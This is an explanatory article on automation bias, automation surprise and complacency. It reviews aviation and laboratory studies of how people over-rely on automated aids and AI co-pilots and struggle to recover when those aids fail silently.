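# Automation bias and automation surprise: how people rely on AI co-pilots, and why they struggle to recover when automation fails

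## What a co-pilot system asks of the person in charge

Automation bias and automation surprise are two problems people have when a machine does part of their job. Automation bias means relying on the machine's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Automation surprise occurs when a user discovers that the machine is not doing what they thought it was doing. Researchers first studied both mainly in aircraft cockpits and control rooms, and the same questions have since come up about cars, medical software and AI assistants. All of these are co-pilot systems, in which a machine advises or acts and a person stays responsible for the result.

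### One failure in five stages

In an invented example, a woman supervises a frozen-food warehouse at night. An automatic controller reads a temperature sensor and switches the compressors on and off to hold the store at −20 °C. It has worked without trouble for eleven months, and she now glances at its screen a few times a shift while she does her paperwork. At ten past one, the sensor sticks. It keeps sending −20 while the air warms, so the controller leaves the compressors off. No alarm sounds, because the alarm relies only on that sensor's reading, which looks normal. She twice walks past a dial thermometer by the loading door without reading it.

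At twenty to four she realizes that the machine room has been silent since her break. She had assumed the compressors were running. She first thinks they have broken down and spends twenty-five minutes checking fuses and breakers, which are all fine. She reads the dial only after that, and compares its −12 with the screen. The compressors work, but the controller is keeping them off because of a false reading. Now she has to run them by hand. She will save the stock if she remembers the start-up sequence, but some of it will thaw if she last did it in training a year ago and has to look for the manual.

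| Stage | It begins when | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | the person hands the task to the machine | eleven months, up to 01:10 |
| Failure | the machine stops doing the task properly | 01:10 |
| Detection | the person notices that something is wrong | 03:40 |
| New understanding | the person finds an explanation that fits what is observed | 04:05 |
| Corrective action | the person acts on that explanation | after 04:05 |

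Automation bias does most of its harm between failure and detection. Here that period lasted two and a half hours, while the correct temperature was displayed on the wall. The habit behind the bias formed earlier, during normal work. The bias can also continue after detection. While testing fuses, the supervisor still believed the −20 on the screen, which kept her from the right explanation. Automation surprise occurs at detection, in this case at 03:40. The slow recovery afterwards is a consequence, with several possible causes, including a wrong first guess and a rusty skill.

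Some failures skip some of the five stages. If the machine had wrongly told her to throw out a pallet and she had done so, she would have acted wrongly as soon as it failed and might never have detected the failure. Researchers call that a commission error, and her failure to notice the warming store an omission error.

### From doing the task to supervising it

The supervisor in this story is responsible for the temperature, although she doesn't do the cooling herself. In February 1983, nine experts met in Sarasota, Florida, to discuss how to study jobs like hers. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), defines supervisory control as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn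 them into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results.

The supervisor's work then runs in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because the warehouse supervisor lost her twenty-five minutes in diagnosis.

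The staff analogy also shows that a supervisor gives up direct contact with the process. She sees it and acts on it through the computer, so if the computer's information is wrong, her understanding will be wrong too. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that activity at one level of such a layered system tends to be hidden from the other levels, which is efficient in normal operation but makes abnormal situations very hard to assess. They also observe that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little spends time checking low-level functions and may end up doing the job by hand.

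How much is left for the person depends on what the machine does. It may report (a screen shows the temperature), recommend (a message advises a check of the second compressor) or act (the controller switches the compressors itself). In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The first two correspond roughly to reporting, the third to recommending and the fourth to acting. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one product can automate all four to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a design first by its consequences for human performance and only then by factors such as the machine's reliability.

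These differences change how a failure causes harm. A false report does harm only if someone relies on it, and a bad recommendation only if someone accepts it. A wrong action keeps doing harm until someone notices and stops it.

NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the American road-safety agency, shows how the driver's role changes as cars become more automated. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must do all the monitoring. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no driver within its service area. The Level 3 driver relies on the system to request a takeover, but it makes no request if it fails silently.

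A similar scale now exists for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks them by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At the operator level, the lowest, the user does the long-term planning and the agent helps on demand, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. How to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals is an open question, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

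Programmers have already moved partway from doing the work to supervising it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes software developers who increasingly supervise work they have handed to coding agents, and *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes the engineer's role changing from author to "editor-of-record".

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why supervising is hard appeared in the same year as the Florida workshop. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, took only five pages over it. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and she wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument goes roughly like this:

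1. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever he or she can. The operator keeps the remainder, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After long enough as a monitor the expert may handle the plant like a novice, and then has trouble telling a fault in the plant from the effects of a clumsy correction.
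3. It also requires knowledge. People retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They need a picture of its present state too. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up, which nobody can do in an emergency.
4. Watching does not keep a person ready. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to the effect that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Keeping a log is no cure, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.
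5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong with the process. The operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter load, and the automated job has supplied neither.

Her "final irony" follows: the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. In the warehouse, a controller would do this if it ran a weakening compressor for longer and longer each night. She concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also argues that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the person who has to approve that decision has an impossible task, because they lack the means to judge it.

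Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and observation of plants, and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. She is not arguing against automation. She reports an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. She also notes that operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent, so her argument applies most to machines that hardly ever fail. Her suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator.

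Writers on AI have adopted almost all of this argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the office version, in which workers stop producing text or analysis and start verifying what the AI has produced. As *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes, generative AI moves people from supervising a process to evaluating a piece of work. The half-hour limit on attention applies less directly to someone reading a finished draft, who is not waiting for a rare signal on a dial and can usually stop and go back. The problem of checking still applies fully. A lawyer who no longer does the research has to judge research done by a system that her firm may have bought because it is faster and wider-ranging than she is.

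### Why "co-pilot", and why aviation

Software companies borrowed the term "co-pilot" from aviation to describe this arrangement. Sellen and Horvitz defend the metaphor in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, first circulated in 2023. Both work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. They say the metaphor implies a partner that works under human direction, converses fluently, has some agency in pursuing shared goals, brings skills that complement the pilot's, and can serve as a backup by monitoring the situation and taking over tasks when needed. They emphasize human direction most. The pilot makes the critical decisions and bears ultimate responsibility.

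The co-pilot comparison overstates what some products do. A human co-pilot is a trained pilot who can land the aircraft and tell the captain that he is making a mistake. (Even this safeguard sometimes fails. Sellen and Horvitz cite the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain was a contributing factor.) A tool that drafts text on request provides no such backup. With agents, the roles nearly reverse, because the machine does the work and the person becomes the backup.

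The later version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in *Communications of the ACM*, grants that human oversight does not always improve results and that machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. It argues for keeping a person in charge partly so that it is clear who is accountable. But a firm can make someone answerable for an AI system's errors without giving that person any realistic chance of catching them.

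The better reason for looking to aviation is its evidence on failure and recovery, which is hard to match elsewhere. Airlines routinely simulate faults in training so that crews practise flying by hand and diagnosing what has gone wrong. Researchers use simulators too. Sheridan and Hennessy note that real operations are realistic but allow little experimental control, whereas a good simulation lets the experimenter cause a failure and watch what happens. Pilots also report incidents that ended harmlessly, so some successful recoveries are recorded. After an accident, investigators can use flight recorders to time the kinds of stages that were invented for the warehouse story.

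The record of errors and accidents is biased. Bainbridge warned that people may report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from. Accident files also contain little about the flights on which automation prevented a crash. Chialastri, writing on automation in aviation, holds that it helped drive down the accident rate but also caused new types of accident. The cockpit is also a favourable setting, because pilots are professionals with recurrent training, while most people who use an AI assistant have never practised handling its failure. A finding from aviation is therefore a good hypothesis about AI systems, but it still needs testing on them.

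Writers often call both automation bias and automation surprise cognitive biases, which implies that the fault lies in the user's thinking. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to the wider habit of treating people as the unreliable component. On their view, systems mostly work because people adapt to what the designers failed to foresee. Their example of an automation surprise is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software that, by their account, neither the pilots nor the airlines knew existed pushed the nose down. It is hard to see what bias those crews could have corrected. The term fits automation bias better, but that depends on whether people with an aid make errors that they would not make when doing the same task without one.

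## Automation bias: missing what the aid misses, following it when it is wrong

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, of San Francisco State University, ran experiments to find out whether people with an automated aid make errors that they would not make without it. They named the problem automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats their group's 1998 definition as paradigmatic. That definition covers omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or effort-saving rule of thumb, is roughly that nothing is wrong if the aid is silent, and that one should do whatever it recommends.

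A pilot makes an omission error if, for example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its assigned altitude, no alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing even though the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan. Shutting down a healthy engine because a computer recommends it is a commission error, whether the pilot never checked the gauges or checked and disregarded them.

In both examples, the pilot could have learned the truth from another source in the cockpit. Jovchevski and colleagues regard this as part of the concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction that the flight instruments visibly contradict shows automation bias. If nothing in the cockpit contradicted the instruction, the pilot just had bad information.

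Mosier and Skitka have also used "automation bias" to mean the tendency to rely on the aid, whether or not an error follows. That sense is more useful, because someone can rely on an aid without making errors as long as the aid is right.

### The same flights with and without an aid

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the group's main test. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a coloured waypoint on the map, they pressed one of two buttons. If one gauge moved into its red zone, they pressed the matching button, and if three did so together, they pressed a reset button. A gauge went back to normal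 after ten seconds, even if the participant had missed the event.

Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the map and the gauges were always right. Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, missed six, and gave wrong directions for the other six.

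Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without one. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the map or a gauge on the same screen contradicted every one. Nine of the 39 aided students in the analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

Yet the aided students had a higher total score, 88.67 against 83.68. The table shows where the difference came from. Skitka reports the first and last rows and the error counts, and the other figures come from subtracting those.

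| Events | Number | Handled properly, with aid | Handled properly, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

So the aid gained its users about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. The abstract of the published article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), emphasizes that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all the events combined.

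The aided students scored 88.67 in total, barely more than the 88 they would have scored by following every recommendation without looking at a gauge. They caught some of the aid's errors but made almost as many mistakes of their own.

The discussion in Skitka's NASA report gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today, a trade publication that covered the 1999 article, reports that aided students missed 41% of these events and unaided students 3%, which agrees with the averages. It gives 65% as the rate at which students obeyed false prompts, which matches the average of 3.92 out of six. The NASA report seems to have put this commission error rate where the accuracy on unannounced events should be.

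The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the unaided students' near-perfect result on the six unannounced events slightly overstates their accuracy. On ordinary events, the unaided students were right only 82% of the time. For the six unannounced events, the experimenters counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one, because they wanted to measure attention. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them. The students were also novices with ten minutes of practice, and the aid failed twelve times in little more than an hour, far more often than most equipment that people come to rely on.

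### Did the students trust the aid too much?

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so their estimates don't support over-trust, the belief that a machine is more reliable than it is, as an explanation. The aid announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%. They also thought that about 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were. A typical student thought that nearly one directive in five was wrong and knew that the gauges were never wrong, yet followed the aid on about two of every three occasions when it conflicted with the gauges.

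The differences between students seem to give more support to the over-trust explanation. Skitka's group correlated the aided students' questionnaire answers with their errors. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that students who agreed more strongly, or gave a higher estimate, tended to make more errors.

| Questionnaire answer | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
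| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The two correlations for missed events were not statistically significant, but the other six were. The report's text says the bottom two rows show that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and it calls the overall picture "somewhat contradictory". But those rows record how often students thought the aid had failed, so a negative correlation means that students who thought it less reliable made fewer errors. If the rows are labelled correctly, the text has the sign backwards and there is no contradiction, because the bottom two rows and the top row all suggest that students who had a higher opinion of the aid made more errors.

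This still does not show that trust caused the errors, because the students filled in the questionnaire after flying. Students who watched the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's failures and rated it lower for that reason, while those who never looked would have had little evidence against it. Their high opinion of the aid could therefore be a result of their inattention rather than its cause.

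The strongest correlation is with off-loading responsibility. Skitka compares this to social loafing, the well-documented tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. On this account, people treat the aid as another member of the team and feel less need to watch the gauges once it is monitoring them. If so, someone could have a fairly low opinion of the aid and still leave the work to it, as people do with colleagues.

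Later findings suggest that trust matters more in some settings than others. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found in 2000 that believing computers to be superior was only weakly linked to commission errors. The link had been strong in the group's earlier work, where all the relevant data were easy to see. They reasoned that when information takes effort to obtain, the most important factor is whether a person makes that effort.

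### A second person, an order, a prompt and a lesson

A second person might catch what one person misses while relying on the aid. Skitka's group tested this with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs, on a shorter version of the same task with the same six silent failures and six wrong directives. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. The "pilot" worked the joystick and buttons, and the "co-pilot" also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

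The experimenters also varied the instructions. They told one group that it *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and another that it *must* check every directive. A third group was also ordered to check every directive, and received an explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. In each group, half the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

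Across all conditions the students and pairs made on average 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The second person made no significant difference to either, and nor did the "Verify" prompt. Only the type of training had an effect, and only on commission errors:

- 3.84 wrong directives followed after the normal training
- 3.31 after the order to verify
- 2.59 after the explanation of automation bias

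The order to verify did not reliably work better than the normal training, but the explanation worked better than both. The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the normal training, though students who had just heard it still followed more than two in five wrong directives. It did not reduce omission errors. The abstract of the journal version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also reports that training on the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

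A plausible reason for this difference is that a directive gives people an occasion to check. Someone who remembers the lesson can stop at each message and look at the gauge. When the aid fails silently, people can catch the problem only by scanning the whole time, and a warning at the start of the session may not keep them scanning for long. This doesn't explain as easily why the prompt failed, since it came at exactly the right moment. But it also came with every correct directive, and the students may have stopped reading it.

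If one person misses about three unannounced events in ten, two equally watchful people who miss events independently should both miss only about one in ten. The pairs missed far more than that. Either they relied on each other as well as on the aid, or both tended to stop watching at the same moments, or the co-pilots were too busy multiplying. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not test a second person whose only task was to monitor. NASA ran a parallel study with two-person crews of real pilots, and Skitka reports that the bias persisted there too, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

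### Not looking, or looking and discounting

People might follow a wrong directive because they never look at the gauge, or because they look at it and decide that the computer is more likely to be right. Making the gauge easier to notice should help in the first case but would do little in the second.

To separate them, Skitka's group used written scenarios that gave people both sources at once. In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. They hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer warns that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, under different stated reliabilities (90%, 80% or 50% for the computer, and the same for the gauges) and with the nearest airport close or far away. The experimenters scored each choice +1 for following the computer or −1 for following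 the gauges. Because the design was balanced, someone who favored neither source would average zero.

The overall average was 0.01, with −0.01 for a scenario about an overheating car (69 students) and 0.04 for one about a nuclear reactor (61 students). Students mostly went with the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that commission errors come from a "short-circuited" analysis, in which people act before looking at the other evidence, and that people don't generally discount that evidence once they have seen it.

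Individual scores in the aircraft scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which the averages don't show. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Personality tests did not explain who leaned which way. Each of the three studies found a weak link between one trait and following the computer, but the trait differed each time, as would happen by chance if enough traits were tested.

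The car and reactor scenarios also revealed a bias towards action. In both, one source recommended acting (stopping the car, shutting down the reactor) and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students tended to follow the source that recommended action, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the car scenario, this preference appeared when it was safe to stop, but not in a dangerous neighbourhood. In the reactor scenario, it was strongest when failing to act might release radioactivity.

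In the flight experiments, the aid's wrong directives were always instructions to act, while the gauges usually indicated that no action, or a different one, was right. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may reflect a preference for action that has nothing to do with computers, but nobody measured how many. That preference can't explain the omission errors, where the gauges indicated that a response was needed and the students made none.

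The scenario studies support a narrower conclusion than Skitka draws from them. They are good evidence that students did not regard computers as inherently more believable than gauges. But the students read that one source was right 80% of the time and the other 50%, which made the correct choice obvious, and they had no joystick to control and no time pressure. People might still discount a gauge when they are under pressure and haven't been told how reliable it is. They might also look at the gauge and fail to take in what it shows. Later laboratory work found signs of incomplete checking, active discounting, and looking at information without taking it in.

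Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction between weak and strong automation bias. A user shows weak bias by following the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, and strong bias by following it despite being aware of that evidence. Weak bias resembles negligence, while strong bias is, in their view, a kind of deference in which the person hands over a judgement they had a duty to make. One of their examples of automation bias comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The operators complied with the system's classification of the aircraft as threats although, by this account, they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, so the case looks like strong bias. Skitka's results suggest that weak bias is more common, at least among students.

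### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

Students at a desktop simulator have little training and no pilot's licence at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested professional pilots in a 1998 study. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

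During one flight, the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew gave a false alert of an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indications would accompany a real fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

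When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, many remembered cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to accompany the event. Researchers call this phantom memory. It fits the idea that the pilots had not looked, since someone who checks five indicators and overrules them ought to remember that they were normal. On this interpretation, the alert probably brought to mind the whole familiar pattern of an engine fire, and the pilots later remembered the missing parts as if they had seen them. They may also have wanted to justify what they had done. Either way, when a pilot sincerely says in an interview after an accident that he cross-checked an alert, his statement is poor evidence that he did so.

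Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone to omission errors than the less experienced ones. Perhaps they had learned from years of flying with equipment that nearly always works that they could leave the monitoring to it.

The experimenters also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The experimenters made this comparison after seeing the results and did not assign the feeling to anyone, so the result may only mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. It does not show that an employer could get the same benefit by telling people they are accountable.

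The false-fire experiment had no comparison group of pilots without an automatic alert. An earlier simulator study by Mosier and two other colleagues, published in 1992, comes closer to providing that comparison. Its crews had signs of an engine fire and had to decide which engine to shut down. An electronic checklist wrongly recommended the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional paper checklist. This is some of the most direct evidence that an aid can cause commission errors in professionals, although a fair number made the same mistake without one.

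### When relying on an aid is a bias

None of this settles whether automation bias is really a bias. Following a machine that is right 94% of the time seems a sensible way to save effort. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two philosophical accounts of bias. On the first, a bias is an assumption that narrows the possibilities when the evidence does not settle a matter, and it may be useful. Relying on an aid is clearly a bias in this sense, but people are not necessarily at fault for it. The second account treats a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness. To show that people with an aid are biased in this second, critical sense, one would need to establish something like the following.

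1. *The aid changes what people do.* The flight experiment establishes this for omission errors, since both groups faced the same six events and only the aided group missed many of them. For commission errors an exact comparison is impossible, because nobody can obey an aid that isn't there. But the unaided students' total score implies that they handled those six events almost perfectly, and the checklist study points the same way.

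2. *The person could have used the contrary evidence.* In the laboratory it was on the same screen. The unaided students had the same joystick task and caught nearly everything, so the workload did not make checking impossible. In real jobs it may. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that people make because their workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. They discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving some of the targets that a military AI system called Lavender had generated. If the analysts had no time to verify them, they argue, the resulting deaths are not due to automation bias, and the fault lies in how the military used the system.

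3. *The person had reason to believe the contrary evidence.* Every aided student correctly recalled that the gauges and the map were accurate. The pilots did better still, as they stated the rule themselves (an alert alone is not enough) and had just broken it. This is probably the best argument for calling their behaviour a bias, because it departs from a standard that they accept and no experimenter had to impose. Outside the laboratory the premise is often doubtful. Real gauges fail too, and sometimes the computer is right and the gauge is wrong.

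4. *The errors lean systematically towards the aid.* They did in the flight tasks and with the checklist. They did not in the written scenarios, where people saw both sources with equal prominence. People can also err the other way and reject advice that is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. So the lean is not a fixed preference for machines. It seems to depend on the aid being easier to notice than the evidence against it.

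5. *Checking would have been worth it.* Here the evidence is thinnest. The students scored better with the aid than without it, so relying on it was better than not having it. But they could also have used it differently. Had they kept their 83 correct responses on ordinary events and matched the unaided students on the other twelve, they would have scored about 95. Their reliance therefore cost them up to six events in a hundred, if watching the gauges would have taken nothing away from their other work.

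The last condition, that the attention saved by a shortcut does some good elsewhere, is the difficult one. This experiment showed no sign of it. The aided students did not track the moving circle significantly better than the others, and they rated the work as equally hard, which counts against the charitable interpretation that their shortcut was sensible. However, the experimenters never measured how much an extra look at the gauges would have interfered with the other tasks, and they counted a missed waypoint the same as any other error. In a cockpit, one wrong engine shutdown can matter more than a great many missed waypoints, so a habit can be bad even if it improves the average score.

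## Why people check a reliable system less

The students in Skitka's study missed many of their aid's silent failures, even though the aid failed unusually often. People who have used a more reliable machine for months have even less reason to keep checking it. Researchers call the resulting lack of monitoring "complacency".

The usual definition of complacency is narrower than the judgement of character the word suggests. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set it out in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and this affects performance, usually because the person misses a failure or notices it late. The second part is the hardest to apply, since someone has to decide what the standard is.

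In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens distinguishes complacency from automation bias roughly as follows. Complacent people stop looking at the process the automation controls, so they don't notice when it fails. People with automation bias follow the automation's recommendations without looking at the data behind them.

The warehouse supervisor was complacent about a controller that never gave her any advice. A person can also show automation bias without complacency, by reading every gauge and still following a wrong warning. Complacency and automation bias overlap when people accept advice without checking it, and either can lead to an omission error.

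### Missing failures under constant reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) made complacency a laboratory subject. It tested 40 people in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer, and each person completed four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants had to do a tracking task by hand, manage the fuel, and monitor an automatic routine for detecting system malfunctions, all at the same time. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to catch those themselves.

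The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly all of the malfunctions the routine missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

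So the malfunctions were easy enough to see, but people missed them when other work competed for their attention. The constant condition included people whose routine was consistently poor as well as people whose routine was consistently good, which makes the result partly about predictability. Someone whose routine had just performed badly for ten minutes had a reason to check it again, while someone whose routine always performed the same way had none, even if it wasn't very good.

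Most real equipment does not fail several times in half an hour, so Molloy and Parasuraman ran a study, published in 1996, in which the automation failed only once in a session, either early or late. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late. In a driving-simulator study where the automation also failed once, half the drivers missed the failure. These experiments are closer to real work, but each participant provides only one data point, so the estimate of how often people miss a failure is much rougher.

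Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey report it in experts as well as novices, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But explaining the bias to Skitka's students did reduce their commission errors, so this conclusion is too strong if it means that training and instructions have no effect.

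### How uneventful use reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings into a model, which researchers have since tested in a survey of pilots. The model starts with a person's inclination to leave the automation unwatched. How strong this inclination is depends on the system (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much it does) and on the person (for example, their attitude to technology and confidence in their own ability). Whether the person acts on it depends on the situation, above all how much other work they have and how tired they are.

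If they do act on it, they pay less attention to the automated task. They may look less often, or look just as often but take in less. Either way, they know less about what the system is doing. This has no visible effect while the automation works, but when it fails, they may miss the failure or follow bad advice.

The model also has two feedback loops. If someone checks less and nothing bad happens, the inclination grows, and they check even less next time. Researchers call this learned carelessness. If someone notices a failure, the inclination weakens and they go back to checking.

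In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested how an aid's successes and failures affect how carefully people check it. They had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults and repaired them once the student agreed. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones in a row for some students and after twenty for others. Half of each group had also seen it make a mistake at the start. Failures had a stronger effect than successes, so a user who has grown careless can quickly regain some caution after the aid fails.

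However, the second loop works only on failures that people notice. Suppose the warehouse sensor had stuck for twenty minutes one night in March and then started working again. The supervisor would have remembered an ordinary night, and her confidence would have gone up slightly even though the system had failed. As she checks less, she counts more of these failures as successes.

Manzey's group says the first loop works through trust, which grows with each correct diagnosis and makes checking seem unnecessary. Trust is probably only part of the explanation. Wickens points out that trust, an attitude, is often only weakly correlated with dependence, a behaviour. People will use a machine they don't trust if they are very busy or their employer insists, and will ignore one they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves.

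### What people stop checking

An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows which checks people drop. In it, 56 students used the same life-support simulation. They had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the experimenters had a record of every check.

The students checked less as the session went on, mostly by skipping readings that were useful but not necessary. They still opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Manzey's group calls this an optimization, and it does look more like learning the job than neglecting it.

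The exception was with some complex faults, which could be confirmed only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. This took time, and students with the most automated aid, which carried out the repair itself, often skipped it. That suggests people cut back on checking most when it is laborious and the machine will do the rest anyway.

When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped a necessary check, but the other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

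Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading when the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis, while students who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. The second group seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey's group compares this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at.

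In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, by contrast, between 21% and 75% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly. Students who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without verifying it. People sometimes stop checking and sometimes keep checking without paying attention, and an employer who only counts checks would miss the second problem.

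### What a check is worth

Checking takes time and attention, so at some level of reliability it makes sense to check less. A simple rule is to check when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the system has failed, *q* is the chance that the check would catch the failure, *L* is the loss that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check costs 1, the loss is 100 and a check catches 90% of failures. Then checking is worthwhile if *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%. Below that, someone who doesn't check is behaving sensibly, even though they will sometimes miss a failure.

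The other numbers matter as much as the failure rate. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.11%. If, half the time, the person looks at the reading without taking it in, *q* drops to 45% and the threshold doubles to 2.2%. Inattentive checking is therefore less worthwhile, and someone who notices that they never find anything may stop checking.

For a failure that persists, *p* also grows with the time since the last check that found the system working. Suppose a sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking in any given hour and then stays stuck. The chance that it has stuck is only 0.1% an hour after a check, but passes the 1.1% threshold after a little over eleven hours. So the rule recommends checking the sensor about twice a day.

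(This is a simplification. It assumes that the whole loss follows unless this particular check prevents it. If damage builds up slowly and someone will look again soon, a check now is worth less.)

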